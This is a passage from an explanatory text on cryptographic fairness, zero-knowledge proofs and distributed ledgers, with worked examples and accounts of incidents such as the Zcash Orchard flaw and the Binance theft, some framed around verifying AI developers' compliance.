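For more than twenty years, the best coin-tossing protocols known had a bias far above Cleve's minimum. The usual method was to repeat Blum's toss many times and take the majority, leaving a bias on the order of 1/√r, or roughly 1 in 100 for 10,000 rounds. *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* (Moran, Naor and Segev, 2015) describes a protocol, first presented in 2009, that nearly closes the gap. Its bias is at most about 1/(4r), which for 10,000 rounds is 1 in 40,000, compared with Cleve's minimum of 1 in 80,002.

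Their protocol hides the round in which the coin is decided. In each round, Alice and Bob each learn one bit. Before the secret round, these bits are random and unrelated. From the secret round onwards, both receive the same bit, which is the result. If one of them quits, the other announces the bit from the previous round. Quitting before the secret round gains nothing because the other person's bit is random, and quitting after it gains nothing because the other person already has the result. To gain anything, a cheat must quit in the secret round itself, and can only guess which round that is.

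Alice and Bob can use a secure computation instead of a third party to choose the secret round and give each of them shares of all the bits. Either can quit at this stage, but they would learn nothing about the result from their shares. They then exchange shares round by round.

Some computations can be completely fair even without an honest majority. Gordon, Carmit Hazay, Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell found that this is true of Yao's millionaires' problem. In their protocol, the parties count upwards through the possible fortunes, and each millionaire learns the answer when the count reaches his or her own, so the poorer one learns it first. If he then quits, the other can infer that she is richer. If he quits earlier, he has learned nothing, and the effect is the same as if he had entered a smaller fortune. The protocol needs a round for each possible fortune, so the method suits only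 questions with a fairly short list of possible inputs.

Gordon also describes fair protocols for a majority vote among three people and for checking whether anyone in a group has answered yes. Dachman-Soled's *Revisiting Fairness in MPC* extends the majority vote to groups of eight or more in which slightly more than half the members may be corrupt.

Computations without such a protocol usually have a weaker guarantee called security with abort. The cheaters can see the result first and then decide whether the honest participants get it, but they can't learn anything else about the inputs or make anyone accept a wrong answer. In one version, which Goldwasser and Lindell call partial fairness, the protocol names one participant in advance, and the computation is fair as long as that participant is honest. This is useful if the group trusts one member more than the others, or can protect one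 machine better.

Another approach, from the early 1980s, releases the result gradually. Alice and Bob exchange encrypted results, then take turns revealing their keys one bit at a time. If Alice quits, she is at most one bit ahead, so Bob needs about twice as much computing as she does to search for the remaining key bits. This is fair only if their computers are about equally powerful. If Alice's computers are a million times faster, she is effectively 20 bits ahead.

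Blum made quitting unprofitable. If a player who hangs up loses the toss, a cheat can bias the coin only against herself. This works when two players want opposite results. Chung, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss*, studied larger groups in which everyone bets on a result. If at least two players prefer heads and at least two prefer tails, no protocol can protect an honest player from losing out when all the others collude. Deposits that quitters forfeit can also discourage quitting, and a distributed ledger can enforce the forfeiture.

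Finally, the participants can bring back a third party but involve it only if there is a dispute. To exchange signatures on a contract, for example, Alice first sends Bob her signature in encrypted form, with a proof that the third party could decrypt it. Bob sends his signature, and Alice then sends hers unencrypted. If she quits instead, Bob asks the third party to decrypt the encrypted copy. Cryptographers call such schemes optimistic, because the third party has nothing to do if everyone behaves. Alice and Bob are still vulnerable to the third party, since it could decrypt Alice's signature before Bob sends his, or refuse to help Bob if Alice quits.

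### When five servers count as one

A threshold is useful only if the participants fail independently. Suppose each of five servers has a 1% chance of being under an attacker's control at some point in a year, and the attacker needs three of them to read the data. If the break-ins are independent, the attacker has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of controlling three or more. But suppose all five run the same software, and the 1% is the chance that the attacker finds a serious bug in it. That bug would give the attacker all five servers, so the risk is 1 in 100.

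A shared owner has the same effect, and so does a court that can order all the operators to hand over their shares. Different names are also weak evidence of different participants, because one person can join an open group under many pseudonyms.

Outsiders may never find out that participants have colluded. Two operators can follow the protocol perfectly and then compare their shares, and nothing in the protocol's messages will show that they did. *More is Merrier* (Gong, Henry and colleagues, 2022) points out that secure computation relies heavily on the assumption that participants do not collude, although collusion can be covert and undetectable.

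Designers often put the participants' servers with different cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, so that an attacker has to compromise more than one provider. The servers then have to exchange large amounts of data over long distances, which *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025) identifies as a major drawback. Using different providers also doesn't help if the servers run the same code or are under the same government's jurisdiction. Opposing interests, like those of Danisco and the beet growers, are a better reason to expect independence.

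A designer can list every group of participants that might fail together, instead of setting a maximum number of cheaters. The cryptographers Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer developed this approach. If no two groups on the list together include everybody, every function has a protocol that remains fair when any one of the groups quits. Otherwise, Cleve's theorem applies, and some functions can't be computed fairly.

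For example, suppose one company owns servers A, B and C, and two other companies own D and E. A protocol that tolerates any two corrupt servers fails if the first company cheats. But if at most one company can be corrupt, the possible corrupt groups are ABC, D and E, and no two of these cover all five servers. A designer could therefore build a fair protocol on the same servers by treating the first company as one participant out of three. If D and E share a cloud provider, the groups become ABC and DE, which together cover all five servers, and the protocol loses the general guarantee of fairness.

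People may also disagree about which groups belong on the list. *A New Paradigm for Server-Aided MPC* (Scafuro and Verber, 2025) says that earlier schemes for handing a computation to servers required all the clients to accept the same servers and the same threshold, and it proposes dropping this requirement. Rival governments, for instance, could easily disagree about whose servers are independent.

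### Joint inspections and paid auditors

Suppose two rival states agree to limit the training of AI models, and check each other by running a joint computation on their confidential records. Both are supposed to receive a list of violations. With only two participants, one dishonest state is half the group, so the protocol can't guarantee fairness for every result they might want to compute. A state that learns the result first can stop the computation before the other receives the list, and the other then knows only that the inspection failed.

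A company that inspects its systems jointly with a regulator could also quit to hide a bad result. The regulator can partly solve this by treating a walkout as a failed inspection. Everyone knows that the company wants to pass, so this rule removes its reason to quit. The regulator would still not learn the details, and it would sometimes punish a company whose connection had really failed. Alternatively, only the regulator could receive the result. Fairness would then not be an issue, but the company would depend on the regulator to report the result honestly.

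Two states could ask a simpler question, such as "Does either of us object?" This question has a fair protocol because the answer depends only on whether at least one state says yes, though a state could still object without good reason. There may be no fair protocol for producing a detailed report, and releasing the report gradually would favour the side with more computing power. The states could also add a neutral inspectorate as a third participant. With a broadcast channel, the computation would then be fair as long as no more than one of the three cheated. But the inspectorate and one state could together read the other state's records, so each state would have to be confident that its rival had no influence over the inspectorate.

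Independence matters just as much when a developer hires several auditors. If five firms each hold a share of the developer's confidential test logs, and any three together can open the logs and report on them, the arrangement can in theory tolerate two dishonest firms. But if the developer chooses and pays all five, they all have the same reason to avoid an embarrassing report, so five such firms, or even 50, protect outsiders little more than one would.

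A public body could instead choose the firms and pay them from a levy on all developers. The developer would then have no direct financial control over its auditors, but the firms might still share other weaknesses. For example, if they all used the same AI model to read the logs, a flaw in that model could mislead all five.

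## Zero-knowledge proofs: checking a claim without seeing the evidence

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. For example, Firefox attaches zero-knowledge range proofs to its usage statistics. Participants in a secure multiparty computation can use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they followed the rules, without revealing their inputs.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989). They considered a protocol in which Alice has to convince Bob of some fact. The protocol would be secure if an angel, or someone Bob trusted, told him whether she was telling the truth. They wanted a kind of proof that could replace the trusted party.

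### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

In these proofs, Alice (the prover) and Bob (the verifier) exchange messages, and Bob then accepts or rejects her claim. Completeness means that if the claim is true and both follow the protocol, Bob almost always accepts. Soundness means that if the claim is false, he almost never accepts, whatever Alice does. Goldwasser and colleagues required the chance of error to shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n<sup>2</sup> or any other fixed power of 1/n as the length of the claim, n, grows. They required soundness to hold even if Alice has unlimited computing power. Bob doesn't need to know what software she is running, but he must trust that his own coin tosses are random.

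The proof is zero-knowledge if Bob can't efficiently compute anything after talking to Alice that he couldn't have efficiently computed without her, given only that the claim is true. This must hold even if Bob breaks the rules to trick her into revealing more.

### A timetable in locked boxes

Suppose Alice has worked out a university's exam timetable, with three time slots and no clashes for any student. Bob won't pay for it until he knows it works, and Alice won't show it to him until he pays. Mathematicians call the timetabling problem graph colouring. Each exam is a point, a line joins any two exams that share a student, and the three slots are colours. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson gave a zero-knowledge proof for this problem in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991).

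Suppose 100 pairs of exams each have a student in common. Alice randomly renumbers the three slots, writes each exam's slot number on a slip of paper, and locks each slip in its own box. Bob picks one of the 100 pairs, and Alice gives him the keys to the boxes for those two exams. He checks that they contain different slot numbers. Alice then randomly renumbers the slots again, and they repeat the process with new boxes. Over a network, she would send commitments instead of boxes.

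If no clash-free timetable exists, at least one of the 100 pairs must fail the check, so Bob has at least a 1% chance of catching Alice in each round. Her chance of getting through 100 rounds undetected could be as high as 37%, but for 1,000 rounds it is at most 1 in 23,000. Goldreich and colleagues set the number of rounds to the square of the number of pairs. Here that is 10,000 rounds, which reduces her chance to less than 1 in 10<sup>43</sup>.

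### Why Bob learns nothing else

In each round Bob sees two different slot numbers. Alice renumbers the slots at random every round, so all six possible results are equally likely and he can't combine results from different rounds. If she kept the same numbers, he could reconstruct the timetable pair by pair.

To prove that nothing leaks, cryptographers describe a simulator, a program that produces a convincing record of the conversation without knowing any timetable. It works as follows:

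1. The simulator guesses which pair Bob will pick. It puts two different random slot numbers in those boxes and zeros in all the others.
2. It shows the locked boxes to a copy of Bob's program and waits for the program to pick a pair.
3. If the guess was right, the simulator opens the two boxes and adds the round to the record. If the guess was wrong, it deletes the round, resets Bob's program and tries again.

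About one guess in 100 succeeds, so the simulator needs about a million guesses to produce 10,000 rounds. A dishonest Bob might choose his pair after studying the commitments, but this doesn't help him, because he can't tell which commitments contain zeros.

No efficient test can distinguish the simulator's record from a real one. Bob could have run the simulator himself instead of talking to Alice, so the conversation can't have taught him anything about her timetable. The real Alice can't cheat the same way, because she can't delete the rounds in which Bob catches her.

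It also follows that Bob can't convince anyone else by showing them his record, since he could have made it up.

Goldreich and colleagues extended this result to any claim whose evidence a computer can check quickly, assuming that secure encryption exists. Such a claim can always be converted into a colouring problem. They then used these proofs to strengthen multiparty computation. They start with a protocol that is secure only if everyone follows the rules, and make each participant prove in zero knowledge that every message they send complies with the rules.

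### Turning a program into equations

Converting a large program into a timetable would be very wasteful, so modern systems convert it into equations over a finite field. The integers modulo 101 in the hospitals' protocol are a small finite field.

Suppose an AI developer contributing to an industry total has to prove that its secret number of incidents, x, lies between 0 and 31. The developer writes x in binary, using five secret digits a, b, c, d and e, and proves that these satisfy six equations modulo 101:

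- 16a + 8b + 4c + 2d + e = x
- a × a = a, and the same for b, c, d and e

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares modulo 101, so the last five equations force every digit to be 0 or 1. The first equation then limits x to between 0 and 31. If the developer had 20 incidents, a and c are 1 and the other digits are 0.

Proofs about larger programs work the same way. The prover runs the program, records every intermediate value, and shows that each one follows from earlier ones. Some steps, such as a square root, are awkward to express with addition and multiplication. For these, the prover can show that the input and output appear together in an agreed table. Engineers can write the equations for one program by hand, or they can use a zkVM, a system with equations for a whole processor. A zkVM can prove that any program written for that processor ran correctly.

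The prover then commits to all the values, so that it can't change them once the verifier starts asking questions. The verifier could check the equations one at a time, but there may be a billion of them. Instead, he checks them all together. Let e<sub>0</sub> be the difference between the two sides of the first equation, e<sub>1</sub> the difference for the second, and so on. The verifier picks a random number r and asks whether

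e<sub>0</sub> + e<sub>1</sub>r + e<sub>2</sub>r<sup>2</sup> + e<sub>3</sub>r<sup>3</sup> + e<sub>4</sub>r<sup>4</sup> + e<sub>5</sub>r<sup>5</sup> = 0.

If every equation holds, the answer is always yes. If any equation fails, this is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most 5, which equals zero for at most five values of r, so the probability that the verifier is fooled is at most 5 in 101. In a field with 2<sup>128</sup> elements, the probability would be negligible even with a billion equations.

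### The sumcheck protocol

The verifier now has one sum to check, but it may have a billion terms. The sumcheck protocol, from the early 1990s, lets him check the sum without adding up the terms. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) state the general problem, in which the prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial f's values over all the ways of setting each variable to 0 or 1. With 30 variables, there are 2<sup>30</sup> terms, just over a billion.

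Take f(x, y) = 2 + 3x + 4xy, again modulo 101. Its four values are 2, 2, 5 and 9, which add up to 18. Suppose Alice falsely claims that the total is 20.

Bob first asks for a formula in x alone that gives the sum of f(x, 0) and f(x, 1). He will add the formula's values at x = 0 and x = 1. For the true formula, 4 + 10x, these are 4 and 14, which add up to 18. Alice therefore has to send a false formula, such as 4 + 12x, whose values of 4 and 16 add up to 20.

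Bob picks a random number, say 5, and substitutes it for x. Alice's formula gives 64, but the correct formula gives 54. She now has to defend the claim that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 64. Bob asks for a formula for f(5, y). The correct one is 17 + 20y, but she sends 17 + 30y, because its values at 0 and 1 are 17 and 47, which add up to 64.

Bob picks another random number, say 3, and substitutes it for y. Alice's formula gives 107, or 6 modulo 101. Bob works out f(5, 3) for himself, gets 77, and rejects her claim.

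Alice would have escaped if Bob had picked a number at which her false formula matched the true one. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so she had at most a 1 in 101 chance in each round, or 2 in 101 overall. In general, two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a false claim survives with a probability of at most

(number of variables × degree) / field size.

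For 30 variables, degree 3 and a field of size 2<sup>128</sup>, this is 90/2<sup>128</sup>, or about 1 in 4 × 10<sup>36</sup>. Bob receives 30 short formulas instead of adding up a billion terms.

At the end he still needs the value of f at one random point, but in a real system f depends on Alice's secret values. She therefore uses a polynomial commitment, which lets her reveal the value at that point and prove that it matches what she committed to.

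The formulas Alice sends also reveal something about her secret values, so a zero-knowledge version has to disguise them with random numbers. Many systems skip this step. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that cryptocurrency developers often use "ZK" for proofs that are short but not zero-knowledge.

### Proofs that anyone can check

Alice would have to repeat this conversation with every new verifier. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way around this in 1986. Alice hashes her claim and all her messages so far, and uses the digest as the question instead of waiting for Bob's random number. She can't choose a convenient question, because any change to her messages changes the digest unpredictably. She then publishes all her messages as a single proof, and anyone can recompute the hashes and check it.

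With hashing, Bob no longer sees Alice's failed attempts. A 1 in 23,000 chance of cheating successfully may be acceptable when he is watching, but now Alice could privately try 23,000 times and publish the attempt that worked. Each attempt's chance of success therefore has to be far smaller. With the 30-variable sumcheck, a cheat who made a trillion attempts a second for a year would have at most about a 1 in 10<sup>17</sup> chance of succeeding, if the hash function behaves like a source of random numbers.

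Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, explains that designers usually build a zkSNARK by taking an interactive proof, adding a polynomial commitment, and removing the interaction by hashing. The letters stand for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". "Succinct" means that the proof is short. The formulas for the 30-variable sumcheck take up about 1.4 kilobytes, and the commitment adds from a few hundred bytes to several megabytes, depending on the scheme. "Argument" means that proofs of false claims may exist, but finding one would take an infeasible amount of computing.

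In a "proof of knowledge", the prover must show that she has the evidence. Suppose Alice publishes the hash of a password and later wants to show that she is the person who published it. She has to prove that she knows a password with that hash. Proving that such a password exists isn't enough, since one may exist for every possible hash.

### The cost of proving

Checking a zkSNARK often takes well under a second, but producing one is slow. Proving a program's execution can take up to hundreds of thousands of times as long as running the program, according to a16z crypto's *The path to secure and efficient zkVMs*. Systems designed for one type of computation can be faster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of fine-tuning a language model takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

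Xia and colleagues give several reasons why proving a computation is slower than running it. An ordinary program discards most intermediate values after using them, but the prover has to keep and commit to all of them. These values often don't fit in a graphics processor's memory, so the prover loses time moving them in and out. Committing to a single polynomial with 2<sup>28</sup> coefficients (about 270 million) and proving one of its values takes nearly eight minutes on a powerful server. The arithmetic is also slower, because AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits.

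AI models also round their results at each step, but the equations have to hold exactly, so developers usually convert the model to whole numbers first. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, instead presents a version of sumcheck that tolerates small errors.

A proof that takes a lot of computation to produce can still save work if many people would otherwise have to repeat the original computation. Thousands of computers check each new block of transactions on Ethereum, a distributed ledger, and a new block appears about every 12 seconds. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) set a target of proving blocks as fast as they appear, using equipment that costs no more than $100,000 and draws no more than 10 kilowatts, about what a typical house can supply. By December 2025 the foundation considered the speed target met, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum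 Foundation refocuses to security over speed*.

### What users still have to trust

Some proof systems rely on public parameters calculated from a secret random number. Anyone who knows the secret can forge proofs, so several people usually generate the parameters together in a setup ceremony. Each contributes some randomness and is supposed to destroy it afterwards, and the secret is safe if at least one of them does so honestly. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) explains that a widely used system called Groth16 needs a new ceremony for each program, while PLONK can use the same parameters for many programs. Systems that commit with Merkle trees don't need a ceremony.

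A ceremony can fail even if everyone is honest. Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide payments, held one with six participants in 2016. Two years later the cryptographer Ariel Gabizon discovered that it had produced unnecessary parameters, which anyone could have used to forge proofs and counterfeit coins. The ceremony had correctly followed a published design that was flawed.

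Users also depend on mathematical assumptions. Designers of many systems based on Merkle trees had relied on unproven conjectures about error-correcting codes to decide how many random checks a verifier should make. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) proved several of these conjectures false. This lowered the estimated security of the affected systems but didn't show how to forge a proof. The Ethereum Foundation responded by asking developers for 128-bit security that doesn't depend on such conjectures. At that level, a cheater would need roughly 2<sup>128</sup> attempts.

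Hashing adds another assumption, that the hash function's output can be treated as random even though the function is a fixed public program. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov constructed a program for which a cheat could use the Fiat–Shamir method to prove a false result, even though the interactive version of the proof was sound. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, considered the program highly contrived and didn't expect practical attacks. But its existence means that nobody can prove the method secure for every program.

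The equations may also fail to match the program. Suppose the engineer who wrote the six equations for the incident count forgot the one that says a × a = a. A developer could set a to 63 and the other digits to 0. Since 16 × 63 = 1,008, which is 99 modulo 101, the developer could enter 99. In this arithmetic, 99 is the same as −2, so the entry would cancel out two of another developer's incidents. The other five equations would still hold, so the verifier would accept the proof.

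Zcash had a flaw of this general kind for four years. TradeInformer's *Zcash patches critical Orchard flaw that could have enabled unlimited counterfeit ZEC* attributes it to an under-constrained part of the equations for Orchard, the currency's newest system for private payments. The security researcher Taylor Hornby found the flaw on 29 May 2026 with help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Zcash's developers disabled Orchard payments on 2 June and restored them with corrected equations the next day. An attacker could have created unlimited counterfeit coins. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) explains that there was no cryptographic way to prove whether anyone had done so, because Orchard hides payments. The Block's *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting; ZEC drops 31%* (2026) reported that counterfeiting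 was unlikely to have occurred.

Finally, the software may contain mistakes even if the mathematics and the equations are right. In 2022 the security firm Trail of Bits found several proof systems whose programmers had left part of the claim out of the Fiat–Shamir hash. A cheat could therefore learn the questions first and then adjust the claim to fit. zkVMs are especially complicated, and a16z crypto describes them as "still riddled with bugs". Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore released a tool for finding such bugs (*Introducing zkvmBlast*, 2026). It runs the same program on many zkVMs and reports important differences. This comparison could miss a mistake that all the zkVMs share, though the tool also compares them with a separate simulator of the processor.

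### What a valid proof establishes

If all these assumptions hold, a valid zkSNARK shows that the prover knows an input that matches the public commitment and makes a particular program accept. Everyone who relies on the proof has to check which program that is, and whether it tests what they care about.

The input can still be false, as when the developer with 20 incidents entered 2. The program can also be the wrong one. Allen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose owner wants it to stop at stop signs. A proof could show that the car's software correctly processed the camera images, even if the software mistook a stop sign for an advertisement and the car drove on. To prove that the car recognises stop signs, someone would first have to write a program that correctly decides whether an image contains one.

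## Distributed ledgers: agreement without a central record keeper

Digital money is easy to copy. If Alice has one coin, she can sign a message that gives it to Bob and another that gives the same coin to Carol, and both signatures will be valid. Computer scientists call this double spending. A bank prevents it by keeping the official record and refusing whichever payment arrives second. With a distributed ledger, many computers keep the record and agree on its contents without a central keeper.

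Bitcoin, the first distributed ledger that anyone could join, follows a 2008 design by an unknown person or group using the name Satoshi Nakamoto. Nakamoto reasoned in *Bitcoin* that Bob must know about every payment to be sure Alice hasn't already spent her coin. All payments must therefore be public, and everyone must agree on their order.

### How Bitcoin puts payments in order

1. Alice signs a message that transfers her coin to Bob's public key, and broadcasts it.
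2. Computers called miners check that her signature is valid and that she hasn't spent the coin before. Each miner gathers new payments into a block, which contains the Merkle root of the payments and the hash of the previous block.
3. Each miner tries one number after another in its block until the block's hash begins with a required number of zeros. This is the proof of work.
4. The first miner to succeed broadcasts its block. The others check it and start work on the next one.
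5. If two miners succeed at almost the same time, there are briefly two versions of the chain. Miners work on the version they received first, and switch if the other becomes longer.

Finding a hash that begins with five hexadecimal zeros takes about a million attempts, because each digit has a 1 in 16 chance of being zero. Anyone can then check the result by computing a single hash. Bitcoin requires far more zeros and adjusts the difficulty so that a block appears about every ten minutes.

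The blocks form a chain like Haber and Stornetta's time-stamps, but are secured by proof of work instead of publication in a newspaper. To change an old payment, an attacker would have to redo the work for its block and every later one, and then overtake the honest miners. Proof of work also keeps one person from gaining influence by opening many accounts under pseudonyms, because influence depends on computing power, which is expensive. Miners take part because they earn new coins and fees for each block they find.

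### An attacker with a tenth of the computing power

Suppose Alice controls 10% of the computing power and pays Bob a coin for a car. She secretly works on another version of the chain, in which she sends the same coin to herself. Bob waits for six blocks, about an hour, then hands over the car. If Alice's chain ever catches up, she can publish it and take back her money.

Each new block is Alice's with probability 0.1 and someone else's with probability 0.9. If she is n blocks behind, her chance of ever catching up is (0.1/0.9)<sup>n</sup>, or 1 in 9<sup>n</sup>. She may also find blocks of her own while Bob waits for six blocks from the others. The average is 6 × 0.1/0.9, or two-thirds of a block, and Nakamoto used the Poisson distribution to estimate the chance that she has found any given number.

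| Blocks Alice found while Bob waited | Chance of this | Chance of then catching up | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.34% | 1 in 531,441 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 34.23% | 1 in 59,049 | 0.0006% |
| 2 | 11.41% | 1 in 6,561 | 0.0017% |
| 3 | 2.54% | 1 in 729 | 0.0035% |
| 4 | 0.42% | 1 in 81 | 0.0052% |
| 5 | 0.056% | 1 in 9 | 0.0063% |
| 6 or more | 0.0069% | Certain | 0.0069% |

The products add up to 0.0243%, or about 1 in 4,100. This is slightly too optimistic, because Nakamoto assumed the honest miners take exactly the average time. If they are unlucky and take longer, Alice has more time to work. Allowing for this raises her chance to about 0.059%, or 1 in 1,700.

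How long Bob should wait depends on the attacker's share of the computing power. Nakamoto calculated that to keep the risk below 1 in 1,000, Bob should wait for 5 blocks if she has 10%, 24 if she has 30%, and 340, or more than two days, if she has 45%. With half or more, she always catches up eventually. Even then, she can only take back her own payments or block other people's. She can't spend Bob's coins, because she can't forge his signature.

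### Voting and proof of stake

A group with a fixed list of members can vote instead. Suppose 100 computers keep a ledger, and a block becomes final when 67 of them sign it. Two conflicting blocks would need 134 signatures, so at least 34 members would have to sign both. This can't happen if at most 33 are corrupt. Bob can then rely on a payment within seconds. But the ledger stops if 34 members go offline, and somebody has to decide who is on the list.

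Proof of stake makes voting possible in an open group by giving votes to people who lock up money. Ethereum has used it since 2022. Its voters, called validators, each deposit at least 32 ether, worth about $73,000 in early November 2026. A block normally becomes final after about 15 minutes, once validators with two-thirds of the deposited money have voted for it. Validators who sign conflicting votes lose some or all of their deposits. Two conflicting blocks could become final only if validators with at least a third of the money broke the rules and risked losing it.

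Proof of stake again requires a little trust from newcomers. Former validators who have withdrawn their deposits could sign a false history without losing any money. Newcomers and people who have been offline for months couldn't tell it from the real one by the signatures, so they need a recent block hash from a source they trust.

### What agreement costs

A central database is much faster than either ledger, because thousands of computers don't have to repeat its work.

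| | Bitcoin | Ethereum | Central database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple payments per second | About 7 | About 240 | Tens of thousands |
| Usual wait for a final payment | About an hour | About 15 minutes | Under a second |
| Fee or computing cost per payment | About 23 cents | About 1 cent | Far less than a cent |

The ledger fees use prices for 3 November 2026 from Basis Desk's *Binance Details $6.34B Hot Wallet Exploit Path* (2026). A simple Ethereum payment uses 21,000 units of computation, called gas (Xia, Li and colleagues, *Toward Web 4.0*, 2026). The capacity figure assumes the limit of 60 million gas per block that Ethereum reached in late 2025. Fees rise sharply when many people want to pay at once. In April 2024 the average Bitcoin fee briefly exceeded $100.

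Bitcoin's fees also cover only a small part of its cost. The finder of each block receives 3.125 new bitcoins, worth about $242,000 in early November. A block has room for about 4,200 simple payments, so this comes to $58 per payment even when the block is full. Bitcoin holders pay for this, because the new coins dilute the value of the old ones. Much of the money goes on electricity. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated in 2025 that Bitcoin used 138 terawatt-hours a year, about 0.5% of the world's consumption. Ethereum cut its own electricity use by more than 99.9% when it gave up proof of work.

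In return, users get a record that is very hard to shut down. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, though some other ledgers have had several.

### Deposits for people who quit

Ethereum can also store programs, called smart contracts, which hold money and pay it out according to fixed rules. A smart contract can penalise a participant who quits a joint computation. In about 2014, researchers proposed such schemes for Bitcoin, which has a simpler contract language.

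Suppose the three AI developers adding up their incidents fear that Developer C will wait to see the other two column totals and then withhold its own. They can use a contract to discourage this:

1. Each developer deposits $200,000 and publishes a commitment to its column total, with a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated the total correctly.
2. Each has 24 hours to reveal its total, and the contract checks the total against the commitment.
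3. The contract refunds everyone who revealed a total, and divides the deposit of anyone who didn't equally among them.

If C stays silent, A and B receive $100,000 each but still don't learn the answer. The contract therefore compensates them for the unfair outcome without getting around Cleve's theorem, and C will still quit if being the only one to know the answer is worth more than $200,000. If B is secretly working with C, half of the forfeited money comes back to the pair, so quitting costs them only $100,000.

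The deposit must therefore be large, and honest developers have to lock up the same amount. They can also lose it if their connection fails, or if validators keep their message out of the ledger until the deadline. Data sent to a smart contract is normally visible to everyone, so the public would learn the industry total too. A deposit may not deter a government at all, since a state might be willing to forfeit it to hide a treaty violation.

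### Where trusted parties came back

When people own cryptocurrency through an exchange, the exchange usually holds the keys and keeps its own list of who owns what, much as a bank does. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest exchange. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) describes how the attackers infected an engineer's computer through a fake job interview and then reached the company's signing service. Binance's own systems signed every transaction (Donnelly, 2026, *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*), so the attackers didn't need to steal its keys.

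The ledgers worked as designed. Nobody spent a coin twice, and every signature was valid. But the computers that keep a ledger can't check whether a key's owner meant to sign.

Other intermediaries limited the damage. Tether and Circle issue stablecoins, tokens they promise to exchange for dollars, and both can freeze them. *Masks Off* (Torpey, 2026) reports that they froze more than $2.3 billion. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that about $3 billion was frozen in all, while several platforms said they were decentralised and couldn't block anyone. (North Korea denies involvement.) Circle's chief executive had said earlier in the year that it would freeze tokens only on the orders of a court or the police, but this time it acted within about an hour. Holders of these tokens therefore depend on the issuer's judgement. Binance's customers also depended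 on the company's promise to reimburse them in full. *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Binance's reserves in the stolen currencies covered 90% of the loss.

Some services have since deliberately slowed payments. Unit, which moves assets between ledgers, now delays deposits and withdrawals so it has time to identify stolen money (Claims Journal's *A $6 Billion Hack Puts Crypto's Wall Street Rebellion on Trial* (2026)).

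Smart contracts also need information from outside the ledger, such as prices, which they get from a data feed called an oracle. Allen and colleagues explain that an oracle can show which website a weather report came from, but not whether it rained. Xia, Li and colleagues report that Moonwell, a lending service, lost $1.78 million because of a wrongly configured feed. Even an accurate price can be unsafe for a contract to rely on. In August 2026 an attacker drove up the price of a rarely traded token about 100-fold, then used the token as security to borrow $120.4 million from Tectonic, a lending service on the Cronos ledger.

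Bridges, which move assets from one ledger to another, often rely on a small group of signers. Ronin, a bridge for a video game, had nine signers, and any five could release the money. The game's developer controlled four and still had permission to sign for a fifth. In 2022 hackers broke into the company, got the five signatures they needed, and took about $600 million.

The people who run a ledger can agree to change it. Daodu (2026), in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*, reports that Cronos's validators erased 10,961 blocks, nearly two hours of history, to undo the Tectonic attack. The reversal recovered $111.2 million but also cancelled every unrelated payment made in that time. White's *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft* reports that Cronos has few validators and that the exchange Crypto.com controls many of them.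 Daodu argues that Bitcoin and Ethereum are harder to rewind because thousands of independent operators would have to coordinate.

Ethereum's community did coordinate once, when the ledger was a year old. In 2016 investors put about $150 million into the DAO, a fund run by a smart contract. The contract paid out withdrawals before updating its record of what each investor was owed, so an attacker could withdraw the same money repeatedly, and took more than $50 million. Although the contract had followed its code exactly, Ethereum's core developers wrote new software that moved the money to a refund contract, and most of the network installed it. The developers couldn't force anyone to install it, but the network could choose a reversal only because they had written one.

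Mining has become concentrated too. In 2025 the largest mining pool, a service that coordinates many miners and splits their income among them, produced about 30% of Bitcoin's blocks. By Nakamoto's calculation, Bob would have to wait four hours to be safe from an attacker of that size.

### Can users simply leave?

Defenders of ledgers reply that users can choose their intermediaries or do without them. People who held their own keys lost nothing in the Binance theft. Miners can leave a pool within minutes. People who objected to the DAO reversal kept running the old software, and their version of the ledger survives as Ethereum Classic. This is an advantage over a bank, whose customers can't copy its books and carry on without it.

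The option to leave is less useful in an emergency. Binance suspended withdrawals after the theft, so customers couldn't leave when they had most reason to. After it reopened, they withdrew a net $4.6 billion, only 2.1% of its holdings, according to CBS News' *Binance customers withdraw more than $4.6 billion after crypto heist* (2026). Perhaps most customers believed the promise of reimbursement, or didn't want to look after their own keys, which nobody can replace if they are lost. Leaving a ledger is also harder when it carries assets backed by something outside it. If a ledger splits, a stablecoin's issuer has only one dollar for each pair of duplicate tokens, so the issuer decides which version keeps its value.

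### Dated records for AI

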